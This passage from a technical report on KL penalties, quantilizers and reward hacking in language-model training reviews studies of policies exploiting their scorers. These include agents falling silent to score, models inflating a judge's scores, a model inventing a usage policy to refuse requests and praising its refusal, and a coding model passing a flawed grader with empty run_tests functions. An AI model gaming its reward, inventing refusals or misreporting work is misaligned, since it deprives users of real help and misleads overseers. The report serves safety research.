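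A fixed penalty per token proved hard to tune. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty was too small to matter, but a penalty large enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning anything. The researchers therefore built the limit into the network. At each token, the agent chose how much of its remaining KL budget to use, and it could not exceed that budget. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats per episode and four with 10 nats, and discarded one of the four because it got much less reward than the others.

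The agents, acting as the teacher, learned to send empty messages. The student tended to send an empty reply, which the classifier scored as neutral, at 0.5. Warm conversation could score higher per reply, but empty messages take few tokens, so many more replies fit into an episode. The 20-nat agents also dropped the blank lines between turns to fit in more. The 10-nat agents' KL budget was too small for that, and they stayed silent only part of the time.

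Both kinds of agent used most of their KL budget in the first few messages. The first empty messages added a lot of KL divergence because Mixtral gave them low probability. After a few of them, Mixtral gave another empty message high probability, so continuing the silence added almost no divergence. In Theorem 1, the divergence likewise increases once at the switch in behavior and very little afterwards.

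The researchers then had GPT-3.5 Turbo compare pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of comparisons that the first-named policy won. The 95% margins of error are between 2 and 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | Better teacher | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10-nat agents | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Base model against 20-nat agents | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat agents against 20-nat agents | 82.3% | 85.7% |

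In a further test, Cohen and colleagues doubled the length of the episodes to 512 tokens and kept the total KL budget the same, which halved the average divergence per token. The 10-nat agents were silent about as often as before, and the 20-nat agents were silent more often. If per-token divergence measured how strange a policy looks, the longer conversations should have looked more normal. They therefore advise developers to count the total KL divergence over an episode, because the per-token average can approach zero in a long conversation if the agent changed course early and then added no further divergence.

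They also argue that the agents had moved further from real teachers than from Mixtral. Since e¹⁰ is about 22,000, a policy that always falls silent can be within 10 nats of the data only if the teacher falls silent in at least one conversation in 22,000. They find it implausible that so many teachers would repeatedly say nothing to a student who has just written something like "I didn't want to bother you." This is a guess, because nobody measured how often teachers do this. Mixtral learned from documents, not from teachers, and web pages may contain broken transcripts and empty templates more often than classrooms contain silent teachers. Some of the probability it assigned to silence could therefore be accurate imitation of its data.

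The experiment leaves the most worrying step of the argument untested. Theorem 1 relies on reward-maximizing policies having short descriptions because a program can specify them by their goal. The experiment shows only that the policy learned silence, a simple behavior that happened to score well, and the paper acknowledges that this is a weaker finding. No unprecedented event triggered the change either. The trained part of the policy was a single layer on top of Mixtral's internal activations, far less than developers adjust when they fine-tune a model, and by 2026 Mixtral was an old and weak imitator. The paper's remark that all leading language models are trained with a KL penalty is also out of date. The experiment does support the claim that an optimizer can make a large and lasting change in behavior with a KL divergence of a small number of nats, by finding a simple pattern that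 the reference will continue.

### An imitator that asks for help

The paper's remedy is to keep the KL limit and change the imitator. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) had designed an imitator that deliberately underestimates the probability of each action. They adapted the idea from a pessimistic reinforcement learner in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020).

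The pessimistic imitator ranks its hypotheses by current weight. It keeps a hypothesis in its *top set* if the weight is at least α times the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it, where α is a small number that the designers choose. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the top set gives it:

$$\nu_\alpha(a)=\min_{\nu\,\in\,\text{top set}}\nu(a)$$

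These minimums usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks the person what to do. In the coin example, one hypothesis gives heads 100% and tails 0%, and the other gives heads 98% and tails 2%. The pessimistic imitator calls heads 98% of the time, never calls tails, and asks 2% of the time.

If the true hypothesis is in the top set, the minimum can't exceed the person's real probability for any action. So ν_α(a) ≤ τ(a), and

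$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\nu_\alpha)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\nu_\alpha(a)}\right]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}\right]=\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)$$

Any agent within b nats of the pessimistic imitator is therefore within b nats of the person. The overestimate in the earlier decomposition, which the agent exploited, can no longer be positive. An action the person would never take has zero probability under ν_α, so no agent with a finite budget can take it. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that the true hypothesis stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight.

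The twins from Theorem 1 are no longer a problem under this rule. If a twin is in the top set, its predictions differ from the true hypothesis's when its event happens, so the imitator asks the person, whose answer is evidence against the twin. A twin outside the top set has no influence. A pessimistic reference rules out any action that the person might never take, whereas an ordinary Bayesian one rules out only actions that the person is known never to take.

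Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested the imitator on a toy problem with about half a million hypotheses. A travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients, who quit if the recommendations stop fitting their tastes. At one point, the most likely hypothesis assigned one recommendation a probability of 0.22, but another hypothesis in the top set assigned it 0.11, so the imitator used 0.11. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator requested help an average of 487 times, or for about 4% of the recommendations, and no client quit.

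### The price of asking

Cohen and colleagues could not test the remedy on a language model, because nobody knows how to approximate the pessimistic imitator at that scale. Several trained networks could stand in for the top set, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover every serious hypothesis.

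The imitator must also be able to ask a person instead of acting, since its hypotheses may disagree so much that every action gets a probability of zero. Someone then has to be available to answer. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that if you cube the probability of asking at each step and sum over all steps, the expected total is finite. The number of questions can still be infinite. If the probability falls as 1/√t, for example, the imitator asks about 2,000 times in the first million steps and 20,000 times in the first hundred million.

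Their limit on that total is also very loose. It grows with 1/α³ and 1/w, and because α has to be smaller than w, it effectively grows with the fourth power of 1/w. In the restaurant problem, the limit is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ if all the hypotheses start with equal weight. They also acknowledge that the true description of the person must be among the hypotheses, which is often unrealistic, and that designers must estimate its starting weight to choose α.

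When Cohen presented the imitator in a 2021 forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano asked whether the number of questions could be practical. He imagined N hypotheses, one of them true, and N decisions. On all but one decision, a single false hypothesis disagrees with the rest. On the last, all the false hypotheses predict the same catastrophic action and only the true one disagrees. The imitator can't tell the two situations apart, so it has to ask every time. The number of questions grows as 1/w, and w is astronomically small for a detailed model of a human.

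Cohen agreed that the worst case is at least that bad but thought it unrealistic, because most false hypotheses would make mistakes early and each answer would eliminate a large share of them. The survivors would be treacherous, meaning they predict the person perfectly until a moment when an error does the most damage. The AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy sketched an algorithm for the case where the person behaves deterministically. It needs roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ questions, where ε is the total starting weight of the treacherous hypotheses and δ is the starting weight of the true hypothesis.

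The remaining disagreement was about the ratio ε/δ. Christiano thought there was a significant chance that it is 2¹⁰⁰ or more. He reasoned that if a model of a person takes a trillion bits, it would not be surprising for the true model to be 100 bits longer than an effective treacherous one. Cohen guessed that the true model is shorter, because a treacherous model has to compute both what the person would do and when to betray. Christiano answered that a treacherous model could be shorter even if it contains the true one, since a short program can generate a long one and run it. Neither had a proof, and the remedy is useless if Christiano is right about the ratio. Christiano also expected efficient algorithms to run one hypothesis most of the time, so consulting the whole top set could multiply the computation needed for every prediction.

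Another commenter thought that most of the danger comes from differences between gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, and Bayesian updating. These differences limit both the paper's negative results and its remedy, because a trained network may rule out simple behavior that a Bayesian would still consider possible, or allow behavior that a Bayesian would have excluded.

Staying close to the reference also limits capability. A reader of the forum post *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, which shared the 2024 paper, said that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. A second reader replied that wherever a system can extrapolate from past rewards, it can probably extrapolate normal behavior too. The first reader thought that rewards extrapolate further, because a person can recognize a cure for malaria even if no person would have thought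 of the steps that led to it. Cohen and colleagues partly agree with the first reader. They claim to offer a route to decently superhuman, non-catastrophic performance, but say that any limit strong enough to prevent radically inhuman behavior may hold back a superhuman system.

### Using agreement between models

Later researchers have looked for rules for when to ask for help that are easier to compute. The learner in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) acts alone when its situation is close to ones it has already asked about, and otherwise consults a mentor. The aim is to avoid catastrophe nearly as reliably as the mentor does. The learner decides when to ask using the distance between situations instead of disagreement between hypotheses, so the method depends on a distance measure that places dangerous new situations far from those it has already asked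 about.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) comes closer to the pessimistic imitator. Its method takes k existing models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without specifying which. It draws a candidate output from a randomly chosen model and computes the probability that each model assigns to it. It accepts the candidate with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these probabilities divided by the average of all k. If it has accepted nothing after R attempts, it returns no answer.

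They prove that the chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average for the s safest models, under any definition of unsafe. The guarantee has the same form as a quantilizer's, and the method requires only samples from each model and access to its output probabilities. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) develops the idea for groups in which fewer than half of the models behave arbitrarily, and also requires the system to have some chance of eventually answering.

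Kalai and colleagues tested their sampler on synthetic distributions and image generation, not as a reference for reinforcement learning, but the mathematics would carry over. The average of the s smallest probabilities can't exceed the average over any s of the models, including the safe ones. So, by the same argument as for the pessimistic imitator, an agent within b nats of the average of the smallest probabilities is also within b nats of the safe models' average.

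Two obstacles remain. Even harmless language models may assign such different probabilities to long texts that the sampler would nearly always return no output. Models that do agree may also share a mistake. Theorem 1 applies to every careful imitator that has no data on what people do after a new event, so several models trained on similar text could all give the same simple behavior non-negligible probability. If other base models would also continue a run of empty messages, adding them to the group would not have made the teacher speak.

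## The view that the penalty is a training tool that can be dropped

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that developers trained all leading language models with a KL penalty. Many developers have since removed it, for reasons that have little to do with quantilizers or heavy tails. They had used the penalty to keep text fluent, keep training stable and stop a model from losing skills it already had. If other methods do the same with fewer drawbacks, these developers see no reason to keep the penalty.

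*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the alternatives and concludes that the penalty is a design choice that depends on the task and developers can sometimes omit it. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) notes that the penalty slows training and may not improve the result. Developers who drop the penalty often still measure the divergence. Lambert explains in *Lecture 10* of a course based on his textbook that a very large divergence usually means a bug or a broken model.

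### From a controller to a constant

Ziegler and colleagues did not fix β in advance. They chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust β during training. In the rule that Lambert gives, d is the current divergence, d* is the target, and e is the relative error, which the controller keeps between −0.2 and 0.2:

$$\beta_{\text{new}}=(1+0.1\,e)\,\beta_{\text{old}},\qquad e=\max\!\big(-0.2,\ \min(0.2,\ d/d^{*}-1)\big)$$

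Suppose the target is 10 nats and the policy is 15 nats from the reference. The relative error is 0.5, which the controller caps at 0.2, so β rises by 2%. If the policy stays that far away, β doubles in 35 updates. If the policy is less than 10 nats away, β falls and the policy can move further from the reference more easily.

The controller made experiments comparable, because runs with different random seeds ended at about the same divergence. It did not preserve closeness to the reference as a safety margin. If a policy was at 5 nats and the target was 10, the controller weakened the penalty until the policy reached 10, whereas a designer who wanted the policy near its reference for safety would have preferred to leave it at 5.

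Developers later went back to a small fixed β, and many recipes for training reasoning models have no KL term at all. A rewrite of the open-source training library TRL removed its adaptive controller, and the training code open-instruct now uses a constant β of 0.05. With that β and rewards with a range of 1, the cap of exp(R/β) derived earlier for the maximum ratio is about 485 million.

### Clipping restrains each step, not the whole path

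Developers can drop the penalty partly because training has another restraint. He and colleagues distinguish the KL penalty, which ties the policy to the initial model, from *clipping*, which ties it to its own most recent version. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm of early RLHF, each round starts with samples from the current policy. For each token in a good sample, the objective stops increasing once the token is 1.2 times as likely as it was at the start of the round, so one misleading batch can't change the policy much.

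Clipping steadies training but does not keep the policy near its starting point, because each round measures change from where the last one ended. A token with a probability of 1% can rise to about 1.2% in one round, and at that rate it reaches 95% after 25 rounds. Of the two restraints, only the KL penalty compares the policy with the original model, so only the penalty could support an argument like the quantilizer's.

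### Why reasoning training drops the penalty

Reasoning models write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. In *DAPO* (2025), researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong trained a 32-billion-parameter base model to reason this way about competition mathematics, without a KL penalty. They argued that RLHF tries to improve a model's behavior while keeping the model close to where it started. A model that learns long reasoning can end up far from its starting point, so they considered the penalty unnecessary.

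This argument shows only that the penalty would get in the way. The team's choice of reward gives a reason to think that removing the penalty is harmless. Because reward models are prone to reward hacking, the team used a rule that gave 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for anything else. Ziegler and colleagues had kept the policy near the reference partly because their reward model was accurate only there. A rule that compares final answers still judges them accurately when the policy moves far from the reference, but it does not check how the model arrived at them. Experiments are needed to determine whether such rewards are as hard to exploit as developers hope.

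The final model in *DAPO* scored 50% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, while an earlier DeepSeek model trained from the same base had scored 47% with twice as many training steps. A table in the paper breaks down the rise from 30% to 50% by five changes to the training method, and removing the KL penalty is not one of them. The result shows that developers can train a strong reasoning model without the penalty, but it does not show that removing the penalty improved the model.

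The team also found other ways to do some of what the penalty does. In early runs, the model's answers to the same question became nearly identical, so the team raised the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28. This lets the probabilities of unlikely tokens increase more, and it restored some variety. Very long answers tended to contain gibberish and repeated words, so the team changed the objective to give every token equal weight, which penalizes such passages more effectively.

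Several other published recipes omit the penalty. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the developers of the open models GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards. Lambert reports that GLM-5's developers removed it to speed up learning, and that Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 use no KL penalty or reference policy. He also worked on TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, where his team found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward. They set β to zero in the final version.

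All of these developers chose to publish their methods. In March 2025, *DAPO* complained that OpenAI's account of training o1 and DeepSeek's account of training R1 left out key details. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not disclosed whether they use a KL penalty on their current models, or what β and reference they use if they do. The published recipes are therefore weak evidence about what closed laboratories do, though they are good evidence that strong performance does not require a penalty.

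Lambert thinks the penalty matters less now because verifiable rewards are much less prone to over-optimization than reward models. But not all reinforcement learning uses verifiable rewards, and Ackermann and colleagues warn that training without a penalty still risks reward hacking when a reward model or another language model does the scoring.

Agents that use tools have also changed what developers need to control. In a long task, the copy of the model that generates samples may be slightly out of date, or may compute slightly different probabilities from the copy being trained. Lambert's team saw no instability from this in episodes of fewer than five turns, but more in episodes of over ten. Newer methods therefore limit the gap between the two copies, often by ignoring tokens to which they assign very different probabilities. Like clipping, this keeps the learning signal accurate without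 tying either copy to the original model.

### Does training collapse without it?

The evidence on stability is mixed. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained models with 2 and 7 billion parameters to answer questions about distances, sizes and directions in videos. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm common in RLVR that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same question. Without a KL penalty, training easily collapsed, and even the reward for correct formatting, which should have been easy to earn, broke down. With β at only 0.0001, training was stable, and the smaller model's average score on a visual-spatial benchmark rose from 23.3 to 35.4.

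Han, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Aligned Reward*, found that removing the KL penalty had almost no effect in mathematics. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with several reward schemes, with the penalty's coefficient β set to 0.001 and to zero, and tested it on five sets of problems.

| Reward scheme | Average accuracy with the penalty | Average accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
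| Correctness only | 53.37% | 53.97% |
| Correctness and brevity | 52.64% | 52.82% |
| Correctness and relevance to the question | 54.13% | 53.31% |

The untrained model scored 41.48%, so the choice of penalty mattered far less than training did. Han and colleagues infer that training stayed stable and did not take the model far from its starting point. But each run lasted only 500 steps, and a longer run would have given the model more time to drift.

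The two results do not contradict each other, because the tasks and models differ. Liao and colleagues suggest that their result may be specific to visual-spatial problems. Together with the TMax result, the two results suggest that the penalty protects against a failure that is common in some kinds of training and rare in others.

Neither study supports the quantilizer's argument, even where the penalty helped. At a β of 0.0001, an increase of 0.01 in average reward offsets the penalty on 100 nats of divergence, though only 13.8 nats are needed for the policy to always produce an output that the reference produces one time in a million. A penalty this weak can stabilize training without limiting the policy that results. The visual-reasoning models also learned to exploit their format reward while the penalty was on.

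### Staying close without a penalty

A policy trained without the penalty doesn't necessarily move far from the reference model. Lambert shows a run that trained a 7-billion-parameter base model with β at zero for about a million episodes. The reward climbed, while the divergence from the reference rose, then levelled off and fluctuated irregularly. He calls this pattern healthy.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that, of the many policies that can solve a new task, reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the original model. The training is *on-policy*, meaning that the model learns from its own samples, so it can only reinforce outputs that it already produces with some regularity. Fine-tuning on demonstrations instead pulls the model toward whatever the demonstrators wrote, which may be far from its own outputs.

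They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up objects. For each task, they trained some models by reinforcement learning, with a pass/fail reward and no KL penalty, and others on demonstrations. They repeated this with dozens of settings and compared models that had learned the new task equally well. Reinforcement learning barely changed scores on unrelated benchmarks, but fine-tuning on demonstrations lowered them, most sharply in mathematics.

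A smaller experiment tested whether KL divergence explains the difference. A network learned to label images of digits as odd or even, and could answer with any digit of the right parity, so many policies were equally correct. The network had also learned to recognize clothing, and the researchers measured how much of that it forgot. Forgetting followed the same curve for both training methods when plotted against divergence from the original network. The curve explained 96% of the variation in forgetting here and 71% in the language models. Fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the researchers chose demonstrations as close as possible to the original network's own answers.

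The result surprised researchers because reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimizes the direction of KL divergence that favors concentrating on a few kinds of output, which might be expected to erase the rest. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) studies this with simple bell-shaped distributions. Fine-tuning on demonstrations can cause less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the starting policy has a single peak. But a language model's policy probably has several peaks, and reinforcement learning can then move one toward the new task and leave the others in place.

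An idealized learning rule shows what perfect implicit closeness would mean for safety. Suppose that each output's probability grows at a rate equal to its reward minus the current average reward:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi_t(y)=r(y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_t}[r(y')]$$

With a pass/fail reward and no KL penalty, training raises the probabilities of all passing outputs at the same relative rate and shrinks those of failing outputs toward zero. The passing outputs keep their relative proportions, so training ends at the reference distribution restricted to passing outputs. This is the same quantilizer that the KL-penalized optimum approaches as β goes to zero.

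Real training departs from the ideal because ordinary gradient updates tend to raise the probability of a common passing answer faster than that of a rare one, and chance in sampling can eliminate rare answers altogether. One answer may also be easier for a network to learn than a varied mixture, as it was for Dymetman's small model. The tendency to stay close to the original model is therefore evidence about typical training, but it does not limit how probable any particular output can become.

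Even the closest solution to a hard task can be far from the original model. If that model solves a problem once in a million attempts, the nearest policy that always solves it is 13.8 nats away. On-policy learning can therefore favor nearby solutions even though, as *DAPO* reports, models trained on long reasoning move far from where they started.

RLHF penalizes a different divergence from the one that predicted forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues averaged over the original model's outputs, so their measure rises mainly when the model loses old behavior. If an output's probability rises from one in a million to 10%, their measure rises by only 0.11 nats, while the divergence that RLHF penalizes rises by 1.06 nats. A model can therefore keep nearly all its old skills while acquiring a dangerous new behavior.

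Implicit closeness weakens one argument for the explicit KL penalty, since removing the penalty may change the policy less than a safety theorist would expect. But a designer can state a β or a KL budget before training and check it afterwards. Implicit closeness depends on the learning rate, the length of training and the source of the data, and mixing in demonstrations from another model weakens it.

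A contributor to an AI safety forum asked how much good behavior depends on closeness to a base model known to be safe. The contributor noticed that game-playing systems of the 2010s often found bizarre ways to maximize their scores, and that language models seemed to do so less. The contributor reviewed algorithms from 1992 to 2024 and found a trend toward limiting how much each update changes the probabilities of actions. With such limits, a model rewarded for leading someone out of a burning building by the front door should be unlikely to blow up the building to get them out faster, unless it has already succeeded with similar strategies.

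That is a good reason to expect few sudden leaps, but a weaker one to expect safety over a long training run, because most of the algorithms in the review limit the distance from the current policy. A series of small, rewarded steps, each slightly more extreme than the last, stays within all of those limits. The contributor conceded that the trend makes such failures less likely but not impossible, and that designers would rather limit changes in outcomes than changes in actions.

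### Training in stages

Developers can keep the penalty in every training run and still lose the connection to the original model. They usually train in several stages, and each stage can take the previous stage's model as its reference. The forum contributor who described the KL penalty as accidental quantilization warned that with this practice the outputs would remain sensible, but many small changes, each allowed by the penalty, could carry the policy away from the distribution people had reason to trust.

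After several stages, the model's total KL divergence from the original can exceed the sum of the stages' budgets. Suppose that the original model produces a harmful output once in a million times, and that each stage has a KL budget of 1 nat measured from the model before it. The table gives the highest probability the output can reach, and compares it with the highest probability under a single budget of the same total size measured from the original model. The figures were calculated for this report from the definition of KL divergence.

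| Stages completed | Highest probability with a new reference each stage | Resulting KL divergence from the original, in nats | Highest probability under one total budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 1.0 | 9.5% |
| 2 | 68% | 8.7 | 18% |
| 3 | 100% | 13.8 | 26% |

The first stage is the hardest because the harmful output starts out so rare. Once it makes up 9.5% of the new reference's outputs, raising that share further adds much less divergence, and going from 68% to 100% adds only 0.39 nats. Three quantilizers in a row, each with a divergence of 1 nat, could raise the same output to at most 20 in a million. Their maximum ratios multiply, so the combined guarantee weakens with every stage, but anyone can still calculate it.

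Some methods update the reference during a single run. In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) did this with direct preference optimization and two related methods, which train a model on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs without a separate reward model. They either replaced the reference with the current policy at regular intervals or blended the current policy's parameters into the reference at every step. Blends that gave the current policy a weight of 50% to 60% worked best. At 60%, the original model's share of the reference falls to about 0.01% after ten steps.

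Updating the reference raised the win rates of models with 6.9 billion parameters on summaries of Reddit posts by 8.4% to 15%, depending on the method. GPT-4 also rated the outputs of models trained this way more highly at the same divergence from the original model. Gorbatovski and colleagues concluded that "moving away from the SFT policy is not inherently bad" if the metrics improve (SFT, supervised fine-tuning, is training on demonstrations). Ackermann and colleagues likewise found that resetting the reference during RLHF led to policies on which the reward model was more accurate.

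These findings count against the idea that distance from the original model always lowers quality. They do not address the argument for quantilizers, which concerns harms that nobody is measuring. A designer who trusts the original model because of its long record of harmless use does not have the same reason to trust a reference model that training produced a few hundred steps ago.

He and colleagues propose a compromise that keeps part of the old anchor. They penalize divergence from both the initial model π₀ and the current policy π_t, which they prove is equivalent to penalizing divergence from a mixture of the two. If w is the weight on the initial model, the best policy for the next round is

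$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)^{w}\,\pi_t(y)^{1-w}\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

In their tests, an automated judge preferred the resulting model's answers to those of ordinary PPO about 59% of the time. The formula also implies that, if the reward stays the same and each round reaches its optimum, the policy approaches the optimum of an ordinary penalty measured from π₀, with β replaced by wβ. If w is 0.1, the penalty has a tenth of its nominal strength but is still measured from the original model. If w is zero, the reward's influence grows with every round without limit.

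Later fine-tuning can also undo what an earlier stage achieved, even when the new training isn't aimed at anything harmful. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) fine-tuned RLHF-trained models on grade-school mathematics problems, with settings from cautious to aggressive. The further a model moved from its starting point, the lower its scores for both safety and helpfulness. Most settings kept the divergence within 0.3 nats per token, which adds up to as much as 60 nats over a 200-token answer.

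## Does the penalty reduce reward hacking in experiments?

Experiments have produced mixed results on how much the KL penalty protects against reward hacking, so it is unclear how much protection developers lose when they drop it. In one experiment, a penalty kept hacking at zero. In another, no setting of the penalty made a visible difference. In a third, the penalty left the model less accurate than training without it.

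Without a KL penalty, true quality typically rises with the proxy reward for a while and then falls. A penalty can help in two ways. It may keep the policy at an earlier point on this curve, which a developer could also do by stopping training sooner or lowering the learning rate. Or it may improve the trade-off itself, so that the policy has higher true quality at the same proxy reward or the same KL divergence.

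### Early tests

In 2019, Carey tested quantilization on modified versions of two simulated control problems (Mountain Car and Hopper) and the Atari game Video Pinball. The agents optimized a proxy reward, and Carey scored them on a separate true reward. Quantilization did better than the baselines. The tests involved no language model or KL penalty, so they support the general idea of compromising between imitation and maximization, but not any particular method of doing so.

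For language models, the classic measurement is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments of every policy would have been expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labeled pairs of outputs, smaller proxy reward models learned from the labels, and policies trained against the proxies. If d is the square root of a policy's KL divergence from its starting point, the gold score under reinforcement learning roughly followed

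$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d)$$

where a and b depend on the proxy model. The score rises until ln d reaches a/b − 1, then falls.

Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score that policies reached at a given divergence but did not measurably improve their gold score at that divergence. The penalty made the gold score level off sooner, much as stopping training early would. The researchers cautioned that the result could be sensitive to training settings.

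### A judge that no penalty protected

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated this design with newer models in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI that reasons before it answers. It scored responses from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict its scores, then trained three chat models against the smaller judges.

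Some of the small judges gave a score without reasoning first. Every policy trained against one of these judges ended up hacking it. Most eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the training judge, while their scores from the gold judge fell. With a larger training judge, the gold judge's scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell.

Liu and colleagues tested whether a KL penalty reduces reward hacking, using the largest non-reasoning judge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the policy, and penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The policies hacked in much the same way at every weight. This is a clear negative result, though for only one judge and one policy model.

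The weights were also weaker than they look. The policies trained with GRPO, which divides each answer's reward by the standard deviation σ of the rewards in its group. If r̄ is the group's average reward, each update in effect weighs

$$\frac{r-\bar r}{\sigma}-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\;=\;\frac{1}{\sigma}\Big[(r-\bar r)-\beta\sigma\,\mathrm{KL}\Big]$$

so the real price of a nat is βσ. If the scores in a group have a standard deviation of half a point, a weight of 0.1 lets one extra point from the judge pay for 20 nats. That is enough to make certain an output that the reference produces once in 485 million times. As all the answers approach the top score, σ shrinks and the penalty becomes weaker still, just when the policy is exploiting the judge most heavily.

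A second part of the study shows that an experiment can miss reward hacking entirely if it uses another model to measure true quality. When the small judges reasoned before scoring, the gold scores kept rising throughout training. But Liu and colleagues read the Llama model's outputs and found that it had learned to refuse requests. It invented a usage policy that forbade the request, then added a note praising its own refusal. The gold judge gave such answers high scores even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the trick. The model also fooled GPT-4.1, the judge in a public benchmark, which preferred its creative writing to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. These runs had no KL penalty, so they don't show whether one would have prevented the trick.

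### Zero hacking and little learning

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, measured true quality with hidden tests instead. They trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B on medium and hard programming problems with a deliberately flawed grader. It accepted any answer that defined a function called run_tests, as long as that function ran without an error. An empty function therefore received the same reward as a correct solution. They counted an answer as a hack if it defined run_tests and its solution was wrong.

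They compared four ways of training. In one, *inoculation prompting*, they told the model during training that hacking was wanted, hoping it would hack less when nobody asked for it. The table gives results, with standard deviations, under the system prompt used in training and under one that explicitly forbids hacking.

| Training method | Accuracy, training prompt | Hacking, training prompt | Hacking, prompt that forbids it |
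|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.0% | 0% | 0% |
| No penalty | 45.4% ± 6.3 | 49.8% ± 7.8 | 53.6% ± 8.7 |
| KL penalty, weight 0.05 | 40.7% ± 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Inoculation prompting | 39.1% ± 3.7 | 42.7% ± 10.4 | 39.1% ± 14.8 |
| Persona-preserving penalty, weight 0.05 | 44.2% ± 3.8 | 0.2% ± 0.4 | 0% |

Without a penalty, about 95% of the model's answers under the training prompt were correct or hacks. The hacking spread to other prompts and was most common, at 54.7%, under the generic instruction to be a helpful assistant. The KL penalty eliminated hacking under all four prompts tested, but accuracy also stayed within 3 points of the starting model's and fell slightly under one prompt.

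The policy probably never hacked because the penalty slowed learning so much that it picked up neither the exploit nor much programming skill. The optimum of the penalized objective can still hack often. Suppose that a passing answer earns 1 and a failing one 0, and that on some problem the starting model never finds a solution but hacks once in a million attempts. With β at 0.05, the KL optimum hacks on that problem 99.8% of the time. It also answers correctly nearly every time on problems that the starting model occasionally solves honestly. The trained policy did neither, so it probably stopped far short of its optimum. The paper reports only one penalty weight, and a weaker penalty might have kept more of the skill without leading to hacking.

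### Penalizing changes in another context

The last row of the table is the remedy that Zhao and colleagues propose, *persona-preserving regularization* (PPR). An ordinary penalty compares the policy with the reference on the same prompts that the policy is learning from, so it resists useful and harmful changes alike. PPR makes the comparison somewhere else. The model learns under a task-specific system prompt, but the penalty applies to what it would write with no system prompt at all:

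$$\text{penalty}=w\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\,|\,s_0,x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\,|\,s_0,x)\big)\Big]$$

Here s₀ is the default context, x is a user's request and w is the weight.

The idea rests on Zhao and colleagues' hypothesis that a model's default persona, the way it behaves without special instructions, influences its behavior in every context. Training should therefore affect behavior everywhere if it alters the default persona, but only locally if it alters just a local persona. They fine-tuned 120 models under different system prompts and measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activations from their default state. The further the prompt moved them, the less the learned behavior spread, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

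On the programming problems, PPR almost eliminated hacking, and its average accuracy was close to that of training without a penalty. The evidence on accuracy is weaker, because the spreads for PPR and the ordinary KL penalty overlap.

PPR's success under the training prompt is also surprising, because the penalty doesn't limit behavior there. A policy that hacked on every training problem but behaved as before without a system prompt would incur no penalty. Zhao and colleagues saw nearly this result when they taught Qwen3-4B to hack from demonstrations. A version of PPR cut hacking under other prompts from 69.5% to 10.7%, but hacking under the training prompt rose from 69.0% to 74.2%. They suspect that reinforcement learning differs because a model must produce a hack by chance before training can reinforce it, and PPR makes that less likely. If so, the protection lasts only until the model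 finds the exploit. PPR performed better than the ordinary penalty here, but it is less like a quantilizer, whose cap applies in the context where the system is optimizing.

### A penalty that brought the hack back

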